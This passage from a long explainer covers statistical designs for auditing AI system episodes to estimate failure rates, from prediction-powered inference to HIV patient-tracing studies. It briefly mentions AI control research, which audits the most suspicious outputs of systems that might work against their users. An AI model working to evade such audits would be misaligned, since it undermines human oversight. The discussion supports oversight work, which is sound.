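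| Prediction for each episode | Mean squared error | Standard error with 500 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for all (the plain weighted estimate) | 0.10 | 1.41 points |
| 0.1 for all | 0.09 | 1.34 points |
| Tests that catch every visible failure and no hidden ones | 0.04 | 0.92 points |
| The reviewing model above | 0.03 | 0.81 points |
| 0.5 for all | 0.25 | 2.20 points |

The tests do surprisingly well even though they miss all 400 hidden failures, because they account for the 600 visible ones without error and the audits only have to measure the rest. Predicting 0.1 for every episode gives exactly the same variance as the estimate that divides by the sum of the weights. Predicting 0.5 for every episode makes the estimate less precise than using no prediction.

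Even that poor prediction adds no bias. Each episode contributes the prediction m plus a correction that averages p × (Y − m)/p = Y − m, so m cancels and leaves Y. As with double sampling, the bias depends on the prediction's error multiplied by the error in the audit probabilities. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because it is right on average if either error is zero. A developer who runs her own lottery correctly makes no error in the probabilities, so she can use predictions she doesn't trust.

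Dudík and colleagues tested this by estimating a classifier's error rate on nine public classification datasets. For each example, they revealed whether one randomly chosen label was right, so they knew every observation probability exactly. The estimate based on predictions alone had a large bias. The estimate based on weighting alone and the augmented estimate were both unbiased over 500 repetitions, and the augmented one had the smaller error.

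The variance formula also shows how much a better model could help. Part of the prediction error arises because the model uses the record poorly, and improving the model removes that part. The rest arises because episodes whose records look alike can have different outcomes. Hidden failures often cause this second kind of error, which only more audits or a richer record will reduce.

The bias can return if the developer trains the predictor on the same audits that she uses for the correction, because the predictor may memorise them. The differences Y − m then shrink to zero on the audited episodes, the correction disappears, and the estimate relies on the model's uncorrected predictions for the unaudited episodes. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which Levis and colleagues also recommend. The developer splits the episodes in two, trains one predictor on each half, and uses each predictor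 only on the half it was not trained on.

### How many audits a prediction saves

Since 2023 many statisticians have studied the augmented estimate under the name prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science*. A later version multiplies the predictions by a number λ, which the analyst estimates from the audited cases. When λ is 0 the method ignores the predictions, and when it is 1 it gives the augmented estimate above. With the best λ and many more predictions than audits, the variance with n audits is about

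Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between prediction and outcome. Chen and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb: predictions save a share ρ² of the labels. With the right λ a useless prediction does no harm, and Gao and colleagues point out that even a score that runs opposite to human judgement can save labels, because λ can be negative.

For the tests in the running example, ρ² is 0.57, so the developer could match the precision of 500 plain audits with about 220. These tests never raise a false alarm, and real checks are seldom this good.

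Gao and colleagues calculated the savings for comparisons between translation systems, using all the automatic metrics available for data from WMT, an annual translation competition. The best metric saved 16% of human labels for English to German, 14% for English to Russian, 9% for Chinese to English, 19% for English to Chinese and 10% for Japanese to English. BLEU, an older metric based on overlapping words, saved less than 2% in each of the first four. The difference between two systems is harder to predict than the quality of one. On the English to German data, one of the two best metrics had an average correlation of 0.54 with human scores within a single system. By Chen and colleagues' rule, that would save nearly 30% of the labels for estimating one system's average.

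Newer models don't necessarily do much better on subjective tasks. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference? (2026)* used GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, and its predictions were correct 68% of the time. If wins and losses are about equal and the model errs equally often in both directions, the correlation is 0.37 and the saving is about 13%.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the judge is no better than the system it judges, no unbiased method can cut the number of trusted labels by more than half, however many automatic judgements it uses. In the running example, suppose a judge is wrong on 1,000 of the 10,000 episodes, as many as the system fails. Even if it catches every failure, its 1,000 mistakes are all false alarms, so half of its 2,000 flags are wrong. The squared correlation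 is then 0.44, which is below one half. In the paper's experiments on a multiple-choice exam and a set of chat questions, savings exceeded one half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A developer testing her newest model may have no better model to act as judge. Tests that run code can still exceed this limit if they are more accurate than the system, as in the example, where the tests are right on 96% of episodes and the system on only 90%.

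A saving of 10% to 30% is modest, but the audits also make the automatic scores safe to use. Gao and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals from the scores of GEMBA, a language-model metric, without any human labels. The intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Correcting the scores with a small sample of human labels raised coverage to nearly 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from the human labels alone.

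### When the check itself costs money

So far the predictions have been free. If a check costs c per episode and an audit costs C, the developer has to decide how to divide her budget. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best uniform audit rate when there are always more episodes to score. With e for the check's mean squared error, it is

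p = √[ (c/C) × e / (Var(Y) − e) ]

For the reviewing model in the example, e is 0.03 and Var(Y) is 0.09, so the last fraction is 0.5. If a review costs 5 cents and an audit $50, she should audit 2.2% of the episodes she scores. If a review costs $1 instead, perhaps because an agent has to rerun the whole task, she should score fewer episodes and audit 10% of them. At that price, $25,000 buys about 4,170 reviews and 417 audits, for a standard error of 0.93 points. Spending all the money on audits would give a standard error of 1.34 points. When e is close to Var(Y), the reviews are not worth paying for, and she should spend the whole budget on audits.

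Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena, a collection of side-by-side comparisons. To reach an error of 5 points, the method needed about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would have required. The version they used also varied the audit probability between episodes, but a uniform rate did nearly as well on this dataset. The result is probably optimistic for audits by people, because the expensive rating was a majority vote of ten answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's choices.

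The formula requires e and Var(Y), which a developer doesn't know before auditing anything. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest estimating them from a similar dataset or by fully labelling the first 200 examples. The estimates from a similar dataset gave larger improvements in their tests.

### Using the feedback that already exists

An accurate comment is as good as a perfect prediction of what an audit of that episode would find, so double sampling audits the episodes without comments. The calculation of how many audits are needed comes from postal surveys. In *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, a reprinted extract from their 1946 paper, Hansen and Hurwitz (2004) ask how many questionnaires to post and how many nonrespondents to interview in person to reach a required precision at the lowest cost.

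Let W be the share of cases that stay silent, q the share of silent cases that the researcher follows up, and Vₛ the variance of the outcome among silent cases. For N cases from a large population, Hansen and Hurwitz's variance is

[Var(Y) + W × ((1 − q)/q) × Vₛ] / N

and the expected cost is

N × [c₀ + c₁(1 − W) + c₂Wq]

where c₀ is the price of posting a questionnaire, c₁ of processing a reply, and c₂ of an interview. The cheapest way to reach a given variance is to follow up a share

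q = √[ (c₀ + c₁(1 − W)) × Vₛ / (c₂ × (Var(Y) − W × Vₛ)) ]

Suppose half of the people who are mailed a survey reply, and those who don't are as varied as the population as a whole. If mailing a survey costs $1, processing a reply $4 and an interview $50, the researcher should interview about 35% of those who don't reply. The formula for this share has the same form as the one Angelopoulos and colleagues derived for automatic checks. In both, if the expensive measurement costs four times as much, it is best to halve the share of cases that get it and collect more of the cheap data.

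In the running example, W is 0.9366. The failure rate among the silent episodes is 8.7%, so Vₛ is about 0.080. If the developer uses all 500 audits on the 9,366 silent episodes, q is 5.3% and the standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with 1.34 for audits spread over all episodes. Alternatively, she could reach 1.34 points with about 390 audits of silent episodes and save $5,500.

The gain is small because so few users comment. If half of all episodes had accurate feedback, and the other half failed 10% of the time, the same 500 audits would reduce the standard error to 0.7 percentage points.

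Any errors in the comments carry over into the estimate. If 50 of the 450 positive comments praise answers that failed, the estimate will be half a point too low on average. Also auditing 50 of the 634 commented episodes would cost $2,500 and give a rough idea of how often comments are wrong.

### Rare failures

All of these estimates become unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 episodes leak a customer's private data, a rate of 1 in 1,000. With a 5% audit, the developer has a 60% chance of finding none of them and estimating the rate at zero. She has a 32% chance of finding exactly one, counting it as 20, and reporting twice the true rate. The estimate is still unbiased, but a single audit will rarely produce one close to the true rate.

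To see even one such failure takes many audits. If a failure occurs with frequency f, the chance that n random audits all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she needs

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 2,995, at a cost of about $150,000. (If she only wants to find one of the ten leaks in this fixed set of 10,000 episodes, roughly 2,600 audits are enough.) Measuring the rate is harder still. A standard error of one fifth of the true rate requires about 25 observed failures, which means 25,000 audits and $1.25 million.

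When an audit finds no failures, the variance formula is misleading. An observed rate of zero makes the standard error zero too, which suggests perfect certainty. A better guide is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n after n audits without a failure. After 500 clean audits, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 failures in 10,000 episodes.

Predictions also save fewer labels when the outcome is rare. Chen and colleagues planned a study to detect a shift of one percentage point in the share of skin images showing melanoma, which was 1.8%. The classical design needed 1,334 confirmed diagnoses. Using their best image classifier and 10,000 unlabelled images reduced that only to 1,296, although the classifier was reasonably good and ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless image 83% of the time. The savings were much larger where outcomes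 were common and easy to predict. When the task was to distinguish two types of pancreatic cell, a good predictor cut the requirement from 785 labels to 306.

Chen and colleagues' formulas for yes-or-no outcomes show what goes wrong. Take a check that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes:

| Share of episodes that fail | Share of flags that are correct | Audits saved (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
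| 50% | 89% | 49% |
| 10% | 47% | 31% |
| 1% | 7% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The check has the same error rates in every row, but as failures become rarer, false alarms come to far outnumber real ones, so a flagged episode is less likely to be a real failure.

Small counts can be a problem even when failures are fairly common. With the reviewing model from earlier, 500 audits should turn up only about 15 episodes on which the model and the auditor disagree, and the whole correction depends on those 15. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the standard test for prediction-powered comparisons gave too many false positives when the labelled sample was small. A permutation test, which does not assume a bell-shaped distribution, was more reliable. Chen and colleagues found that their own formulas performed worst with fewer than about 25 labels and when outcomes were strongly skewed. A developer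 who sees only a few disagreements should therefore be wary of a narrow interval.

The formulas in this section use the melanoma classifier only to correct an average. Because the classifier also ranks the images, a researcher could find more melanomas with the same number of diagnoses by checking the highest-scoring images more often. She would then give those images smaller weights.

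## Choosing which episodes to audit

A developer can use a score that ranks episodes by how suspicious they look to help find failures or measure how common they are. To find failures, she should audit the episodes most likely to have failed. To measure the failure rate, she also has to audit plenty of episodes that look fine.

Suppose a score flags 1,000 of 10,000 episodes, and half of the flagged episodes failed. The other 500 failures are among the 9,000 unflagged episodes, a failure rate of 5.6%. The developer can run 500 audits. If she draws them all from the flagged episodes, she should find about 250 failures. If she gives all 10,000 episodes the same audit probability, she should find only about 50, but she also gets an estimate of the overall failure rate with a standard error of 1.34 percentage points.

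Targeted audits make sense when catching failures matters more than estimating how often they occur. Researchers in AI control, who look for ways to use AI systems safely even if the systems might be working against them, generally use a fixed number of trusted audits on the most suspicious outputs. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service pursues both goals through separate programmes, with random audits to estimate non-compliance and targeted audits to collect unpaid tax.

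### What a strict cut-off hides

Audits can be chosen by a recorded score without biasing the estimate, because the outcomes are still missing at random given the score and weighting can correct for the choice. A strict cut-off is a problem because it gives episodes below it no chance of being audited, which violates positivity. After 500 audits of flagged episodes, the developer knows that about half of the flagged episodes failed, give or take a few points. She has learned nothing about the other 9,000, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

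She could try to extrapolate from the flagged episodes to the unflagged ones. Say that 60% of the more suspicious half of the flagged episodes failed, and 40% of the less suspicious half. A straight line through those two figures soon reaches zero, implying that hardly any unflagged episodes fail. A curve that levels off at 5.6% fits the same audits equally well and implies another 500 failures. Retraining the score on these audits would still give it no examples of the failures it misses.

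An episode can safely have zero probability of being audited if it cannot affect the quantity being estimated. When Moya and colleagues estimate how to make accepted errors less likely, they give every accepted response some chance of an audit but skip rejected responses, because those can't be accepted errors.

### The allocation with the smallest error

The best audit probabilities follow from the variance of the augmented estimate. Let e² be the expected squared prediction error of an episode given its record, E((Y − m)² | X), and let p be its audit probability, which can now differ from one episode to the next. The variance is

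[Var(Y) + E(e² × (1/p − 1))] / N

If an audit of the episode costs c, the expected bill is N × E(c × p).

Only the term e²/p depends on the developer's choice. If she raises p slightly for one episode, by δ, the term falls by about e²δ/p² and the bill rises by cδ. Each extra dollar therefore buys a reduction of

e² / (c × p²)

If a dollar buys more for one episode than for another, she can move money from the second to the first and lower the variance at no extra cost. She runs out of such moves when the ratio is the same for every episode, which means that

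p is proportional to √(e² / c)

This point is the minimum because each further increase in p helps less than the one before. If the rule gives a probability above 1, she sets it to 1 and divides the remaining money among the other episodes.

So an episode with four times the expected squared error should get twice the audit probability, and one that costs four times as much to audit should get half the probability. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, derive the rule for labels that all cost the same. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces the version for groups of cases to Neyman (1934), who gave each group a number of labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) shows that when the estimate also uses predictions, the standard deviation of the prediction errors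 replaces that of the outcomes.

In the running example, the best available prediction for an episode is the failure rate of its group. The typical error e is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 for flagged episodes and √(0.056 × 0.944) = 0.23 for unflagged ones. If every audit costs the same, a flagged episode should be about 2.2 times as likely to be audited. The developer would then audit about 98 flagged episodes (9.8%) and 402 unflagged ones (4.5%). These audits should find about 49 failures among the flagged episodes and 22 among the unflagged ones, 71 in all, and the standard error falls to 1.15 points. A simple random sample would need about 690 audits to reach the same standard error.

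Four fifths of the audits go to episodes that the score does not flag, because there are nine times as many of them and a 5.6% failure rate still leaves a lot of uncertainty about each one. If flagged episodes also cost four times as much to audit, the rule would halve their audit probability relative to unflagged episodes, and the two groups would have almost the same audit rate.

The most informative episodes to audit are the ones whose outcomes are least certain, not the ones that look worst. If m is an accurate chance of failure, then the audit probability is e = √(m(1 − m)), which is largest at m = 50%. A developer hunting for failures would first audit an episode with a 99% chance of failure, but under this formula that episode gets the same audit probability as one with a 1% chance, about a fifth of what an episode with a 50% chance gets.

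Most of the gain in the example comes from using the score in the estimate, and the unequal probabilities add little. If the developer audits 5% of each group and combines the two failure rates in proportion to group size, the standard error is already down to 1.20 points, which saves 20% of the audits. Moving audits towards the flagged group saves another 9% of what is left. In general, when costs are equal and audits are a small share of the episodes, this second saving is about

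Var(e) / E(e²)

so it depends on how much the typical error varies between episodes. Suppose the score were much sharper and only 0.1% of unflagged episodes failed. The second saving would then be 76%. Unfortunately, the developer can't confirm that her score is this sharp without auditing unflagged episodes.

She doesn't know e beforehand, so she has to estimate it. Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past cases to predict how large the first model's errors will be. The method in *TS-Neyman* assigns labels one at a time, each to the group where it seems likely to reduce the variance most, and updates its estimates as results arrive.

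### Finding failures or measuring them

The table gives some ways to split 500 audits between the two groups. The standard error is the square root of the sum of w²V/n over the two groups, where w is a group's share of all episodes, V is the variance of its outcomes, and n is its number of audits.

| Flagged audits | Unflagged audits | Failures found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 50 | 1.20 points |
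| 98 | 402 | 71 | 1.15 points |
| 250 | 250 | 139 | 1.34 points |
| 400 | 100 | 206 | 2.08 points |
| 450 | 50 | 228 | 2.92 points |
| 500 | 0 | 250 | no estimate |

An even split between the flagged and unflagged groups seems like a good choice. It finds almost three times as many failures as a simple random sample and measures the failure rate just as precisely, because the precision she gains by separating the groups makes up for what she loses by moving audits to the flagged group. Beyond an even split, she loses more precision for each extra failure she finds. Moving the last 50 audits out of the unflagged group finds 22 more failures but leaves her with no estimate of the failure rate.

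Such a design can include a strict cut-off. She can audit every episode above some score, give each of those episodes a weight of 1, and draw the rest of her audits at random from the episodes below it.

If the audits are meant to settle a decision, the smallest variance may be the wrong target. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) treats the growing evidence as winnings from a series of bets, and shows that the winnings grow slowly if the design rarely labels a prompt with a large possible downside. Neyman's allocation can make exactly this mistake. In one example it labels one prompt only about a sixth as often as another. (Li and colleagues choose audits for yet another purpose, to suppress accepted errors during training.)

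### When the score is wrong

The square-root rule assumes that the developer knows how large the prediction errors are. If she is confident in a mistaken score, the rule can work worse than using no score. Suppose she believes that only 1 in 10,000 unflagged episodes fails, when 5.6% do. The rule then assigns 424 audits to the flagged group and 76 to the unflagged group. Those 76 should contain about 4 failures, each counting as 118 failures in the estimate, and the standard error rises to 2.4 points, compared with 1.34 if she had ignored the score.

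A floor under the audit probabilities limits this damage. Zrnic and Candès mix the rule based on the score with equal probabilities:

p = (1 − τ) × p_score + τ × p_equal

Without past data to tune τ, they set it to 0.5, so that no episode's probability falls below half the equal rate. In the example this gives 237 flagged and 263 unflagged audits and a standard error of 1.31 points, a full point lower than without the floor, because the score is bad. If the developer had been right about the unflagged episodes, the floor would have raised the standard error only from 1.15 points to 1.16.

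With τ at 0.5, even the most misleading score can at most double the term e²/p relative to equal probabilities, so the standard error can be at most about 1.4 times as large.

Without a floor on audit probabilities, a handful of episodes can make the estimate unreliable, as the long agent runs did when each had only a tiny chance of an audit. If an overconfident score gives 20 failures an audit probability of 0.1%, each counts as 1,000 failures when drawn. If the developer's predictions don't help with them, these 20 episodes alone contribute a standard error of 1.4 points, more than the total standard error of a simple random sample. A floor of 2.5% caps every weight at 40 and cuts their contribution to 0.3 points.

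The developer usually gets no warning, because she calculates the standard error from the audits she drew, and they rarely include the episode with the enormous weight. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Pro-Active Inference*, even with a floor. They estimated the fraud rate among 142,404 card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent, from labels on 2.5% of the transactions. Three methods used a model's predictions to choose which transactions to label, each with a floor at half the rate used in equal-probability sampling. The methods' 95% confidence intervals contained the true fraud rate in only 65%, 82% and 63% of runs, compared with 92% when every transaction was equally likely to be labeled.

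Wu and colleagues suspect that the cause is a shortage of labelled frauds, made worse by 39 frauds that the model had given a probability below 1%. A sample that misses those 39 gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. The floor was probably too low to prevent this. It guaranteed each transaction only about a 1.25% chance of a label, and if all 39 frauds had been at the floor, a sample would have missed all of them about 60% of the time. For rare failures, a floor keeps the estimate unbiased but doesn't make the interval reliable, so the developer needs either a higher floor or many more audits.

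She could also choose the mix from data. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimate the prediction errors from an initial batch of labeled cases. They then compare a range of mixes, from the pure score to equal probabilities, and pick the one with the smallest estimated variance. Because the error estimates may be poor, they assume that the estimates are off in the most damaging way, up to a set limit, and choose the mix that does best under that assumption. If they estimate the best mix accurately, the result in large samples is no worse than with either the pure score or equal probabilities. They admit that a poor choice of limit can leave the probabilities too close to equal or too far from it.

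The mix they recommend multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of adding shares of them. This raises very small probabilities sharply but leaves a zero at zero unless the score is ignored altogether, so a developer whose score can produce zeros still needs to set a separate minimum probability.

A simpler protection is to use the score only to sort episodes into groups, then audit at random within each group. Episodes in the same group share the same weight, so one overconfident prediction can't produce an enormous weight. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends groups as a safeguard against badly calibrated scores, combined with unequal probabilities inside each group. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first gave each test question its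 own selection probability, based on how uncertain a smaller model was about the answer. The larger model was often uncertain about questions on which the smaller one was confident. The weights on those questions dominated, and the estimates were no better than those from a simple random sample. The estimates improved when they used the smaller model's uncertainty to form groups instead.

### How many labels these methods have saved

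Zrnic and Candès tested their method on a survey taken after the 2020 US election, on census data and on protein structures. They compared the number of labels it needed with the number two other methods needed for confidence intervals of the same width. One of these methods uses no predictions, and the other uses the same predictions but gives every case an equal chance of being labeled.

| Quantity estimated | Saved compared with labels alone | Saved compared with equal probabilities |
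|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Link between age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two protein properties | over 75% | 20% to 25% |

The last column shows how much choosing the cases adds, so it is the fairer guide for a developer who already uses predictions. The 60% saving is for a regression coefficient, which depends far more on some people's incomes than on others'. A failure rate is an average of yes-or-no outcomes, and the saving for that kind of average was about 25%.

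These savings depend on a decent model. When Zrnic and Candès trained one on only ten survey responses and never updated it, choosing by its uncertainty could do worse than choosing with equal probabilities. When they retrained it after every 100 new responses, choosing by its uncertainty produced a saving of 30% to 35%.

Li, Zrnic and Candès found the same weakness on the same election survey. When the model was trained on little data, the original method was less precise than equal probabilities, and their mix of the two was more precise than either. They also estimated quantities such as the share of news headlines containing misinformation, using GPT-4o's labels and its stated confidence. The model was often overconfident, so sampling by its confidence frequently produced wide intervals. The mix was essentially never worse than either method alone.

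The score itself may be part of the problem. For yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès make the audit probability proportional to 2 × min(m, 1 − m). Before any mixing, a case with a 1% chance of failure is then a fiftieth as likely to be audited as one with a 50% chance, whereas the square-root rule applied to m would make it a fifth as likely. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) fits a smooth curve from uncertainty to labelling probability instead of fixing the relationship in advance. In a comparison of how common enlarged hearts are in chest X-rays of patients over and under 40, its estimates were about as precise as those from nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels without predictions. They were also more precise than estimates using equal probabilities or the original uncertainty rule.

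The gains are smaller when it is hard to predict which of a model's errors will be large. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a version of the square-root rule that also accounts for the cost of the cheap rater. It makes the audit probability proportional to the typical error up to a threshold, and audits everything above the threshold. A uniform rate did nearly as well on both Chatbot Arena and a set of question-answering results with human labels. The unequal probabilities had a much clearer advantage on an artificial set, which kept only the quarter of Chatbot Arena comparisons about which the cheap rater was most certain and the quarter about which it was least certain. A version of the rule given the true errors often did far better than the practical one, so better estimates of uncertainty could bring larger savings.

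Dividing audits badly among groups can add more error than dividing them well removes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's exam answers by the model's confidence and used 200 human labels to estimate its accuracy, which was 80.5%. The typical error was 4.56 points with the same number of labels for each group, 2.46 with labels in proportion to group size, and 2.41 with the best possible split. A simple random sample of 200 answers, without groups, would have an error of about 2.8 points. Equal numbers per group did much worse than that because many of the labels went to groups that contained few answers.

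Liu and colleagues didn't have access to the best possible split, so they had a smaller model answer each question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers varied. On four benchmarks they needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than a simple random sample. They labelled a share of each group proportional to its estimated standard deviation plus 0.75, a constant that acts as a floor. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome can't exceed 0.5, so apart from rounding, no group's labelling rate was more than 1.7 times that of another. They tried constants from 0.5 to 5 and got the best results between 0.5 and 1, so their most successful rules all stayed fairly close to equal probabilities.

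## Random follow-up in medicine, taxation and recommendation

HIV clinics in East Africa have the same problem as the developer, with graver consequences. A clinic usually learns that a patient has died only when a relative or friend reports it, and many patients stop coming because they have moved to another clinic, given up treatment, or died. Analysts usually estimate mortality by counting these patients only until their last visit and assuming that afterwards they face the same risk of death as patients still in care. In Rubin's terms, they assume that the missing outcomes are missing at random.

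### Tracing patients who left HIV treatment

*Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* (Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues, 2008) checked this at two clinics in western Kenya supported by PEPFAR, the US government's plan for fighting AIDS abroad. Of 8,977 adults who enrolled over two years, 3,624 dropped out, counting everyone the clinics tried to contact after a missed appointment. Outreach workers searched for 1,143 of these dropouts and found out whether they were alive or dead in 621 cases.

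One-year mortality was 1.7% based only on the deaths the clinics learned of without a search. Adding the deaths that outreach workers discovered raised it to 2.8%. Weighting the traced patients to represent all the dropouts raised it to 9.2% or 9.9%, depending on the method.

The 2.8% figure is so low because it counts each traced patient once. The 621 traced patients represent 3,624 people, so each should count almost six times. If patients who stayed in care died at a rate of about 1.7% a year, the corrected figures imply that roughly one dropout in five died within a year of enrolling. Dropouts were somewhat sicker at the start, with a median CD4 immune cell count of 162 against 201 for the others, but that gap is probably too small to explain such a large difference in mortality.

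The clinics traced patients by priority, not at random. Patients who had started HIV drugs within the past three months came first, and workers were supposed to begin looking for them within 24 hours of a missed appointment. For patients not yet on the drugs, workers were supposed to wait 28 days. The database did not record why nobody searched for the other 2,481 dropouts, although some had returned to the clinic before a search began. Those patients were alive, so leaving them out of the traced group would make the corrected rate too high. The 95% intervals for the two corrected figures run from 7.8% to 11.5% and do not allow for this. True mortality was almost certainly well above 2.8%, but how far above is less certain than the intervals suggest.

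At another PEPFAR site, in Morogoro, Tanzania, 673 of 1,773 adults dropped out after starting treatment, and the programme traced 91 of them. *Deductive semiparametric estimation in Double-Sampling Designs with application to PEPFAR* (Qian, Frangakis and Yiannoutsos, 2019) estimated two-year mortality at 10.5% with each traced patient counted once and at 19.0% after correction. Two other correction methods gave 19.6% and 21.6%.

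People who left long ago are hard to find, so a programme might prefer to trace only recent dropouts. Qian and colleagues tested this by discarding all traced patients except the 33 who had dropped out within the past year. Their estimate of two-year mortality rose from 19.0% to 26.7%, and the new 95% interval, 24.6% to 28.8%, lay entirely above the old one, which ended at 21.2%. Positivity failed because recent dropouts provide little information about deaths long after enrolment. The model therefore had to extrapolate, and the narrow interval did not reflect this.

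Dropouts do not all need the same chance of being traced. Qian and colleagues report a 2009 finding by An, Frangakis and colleagues that choosing which dropouts to trace based on their recorded histories could save more than 35% of the resources an equal-chance design needs.

### Checking the correction

In Kenya and Tanzania nobody knew the true death rate. Kiragga, Castelnuovo and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up*, had something close to it. Their clinic in Kampala, Uganda, treated 5,633 patients under routine care and also ran a research study of 559 patients, whom staff telephoned or visited at home if they missed an appointment. The study lost track of only 20 people. The researchers corrected the routine figures by tracing and compared the results with mortality in the study:

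| Years after starting treatment | Routine care, reported deaths only | Routine care, corrected by tracing | Research study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 15.8% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 18.5% | 19.0% |

The correction closes most of the gap in the three-year figure and a little over half of the gap in the one-year figure. About half of the deaths in routine care had no recorded date, so the researchers filled in dates from similar patients. Errors in those dates could shift deaths from one year to another and distort the one-year figure more than the three-year one.

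The close match at three years is weaker evidence than it looks. The 95% interval around the corrected 18.5% runs from 12.3% to 27.2%. Also, 89% of the research patients had advanced disease when they started treatment, compared with 71% of patients in routine care. The research patients' mortality may therefore have been higher than the true rate in routine care. If so, the corrected estimate is too high.

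Kiragga and colleagues also tried a formula that requires no tracing at the clinic. It uses results from other African programmes to predict mortality among lost patients from the share of patients lost. The formula gave a one-year mortality of 11.9%, slightly closer to the research study's figure than the estimate from tracing. Results from other programmes can therefore work about as well as a small local follow-up when conditions are similar, but a clinic can't tell whether they are similar without tracing some of its own patients.

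The choice of statistical method also matters when tracing was not set up as a random sample. *Comparison of Methods to Correct Survival Estimates and Survival Regression Analysis* reports that estimated survival among men in a rural HIV programme in Malawi was 84% without correction, 82% with the simplest correction and 77% with the most sophisticated. The study distinguishes between reusing outreach records collected for other purposes and deciding in advance whom to sample. Deciding in advance needs fewer assumptions because the only error left is sampling error.

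### People who cannot be found or do not answer

Of the 806 patients who disappeared from routine care in Kampala, 400 had left no contact details. Staff searched for the other 406 and learned what had happened to 176, of whom 107 (61%) had died and 69 had moved to another clinic. The correction assumes that 61% of the 630 patients whose fate was unknown had also died. If all 630 were alive, only 13% of the lost patients had died, and if all were dead, 91% had. Neither extreme is plausible, but nobody could tell from the tracing data alone whether the true figure was 40% or 70%. A patient who has moved to another town may well be harder to find than the family of one who died at home, which would make 61% too high.

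Low success rates are common in tracing lost patients. *Semiparametric regression on cumulative incidence function with interval-censored competing risks data* describes an East African cohort of 48,691 patients in which clinics lost contact with 20,477, and outreach workers successfully traced 24% of those.

People can also refuse to take part in surveys. *Investigating Bias from Missing Data in an Electronic Health Records-Based Study* (Koffman, Cooper and Haneuse, 2021) studied 2,883 people who had weight-loss surgery in three US health systems. Within five years, 536 had left their health plan, so their later weights were missing. The researchers invited patients who had left to a telephone survey, and 104 (19%) completed it. After weighting the answers to account for who responded, the researchers found that people who left had lost slightly more weight than those who stayed, with little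 evidence of a real difference.

That is mildly reassuring for anyone using the records, but 432 of the 536 never answered. People who have regained weight may be less willing to discuss it with a stranger by phone. If so, the answers are again missing not at random, and weighting by what the records contain can't fully correct for this.

A sample of 104 also has limited power to reveal a difference. In *An integrated approach to test for missing not at random*, Noonan, Adediran and colleagues (2022) study tests that combine the original data with a follow-up sample to check whether the outcome helps predict which values were initially missing. They warn that a small random follow-up may be spread too thinly to detect this dependence, and show how to choose a more informative one. Finding no bias in a small follow-up is therefore poor evidence that there is none.

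*Estimating weighted quantile treatment effects with missing outcome data by double sampling* (Sun, Haneuse and colleagues, 2023) tests random follow-up when everyone selected responds. The researchers compared two types of operation using 13,514 patients whose weight three years after surgery was on record. They hid about 30% of the outcomes, making the chance of hiding each one depend on how much weight the patient had lost. Estimates from the remaining outcomes were biased, especially for patients at the low end of the range of weight change. The researchers then revealed the outcomes of 1,000 or 1,500 randomly chosen patients from the hidden group. With suitable weights, adding these outcomes brought the estimates back into line with the full data. This is good evidence for random selection on real medical outcomes, although the researchers chose which outcomes were more likely to be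 missing and no patient could refuse follow-up.

### Pursuing fewer people harder

Alexander Coppock, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Holger Kern proposed a way to handle people who still don't answer in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes in Randomized Experiments* (2017). Researchers intensively follow up a random sample of the people with missing outcomes, then calculate the best and worst cases for anyone in the sample they still can't reach.

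Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients. It knows that 12 of the 600 who stayed in care have died, and it has lost touch with the other 400. It could telephone all 400 once and trace 100 of them, either directly or through their families. Or it could choose 100 of the 400 at random and keep trying, with home visits if necessary, until it has traced 90. Suppose that in both cases 30% of the patients it traces have died.

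| Follow-up | Deaths found | Possible overall death rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.2% to 41.2% |
| One call to each of the 400 | 30 of 100 reached | 4.2% to 34.2% |
| Intensive search for a random 100 | 27 of 90 reached | 12.0% to 16.0% |

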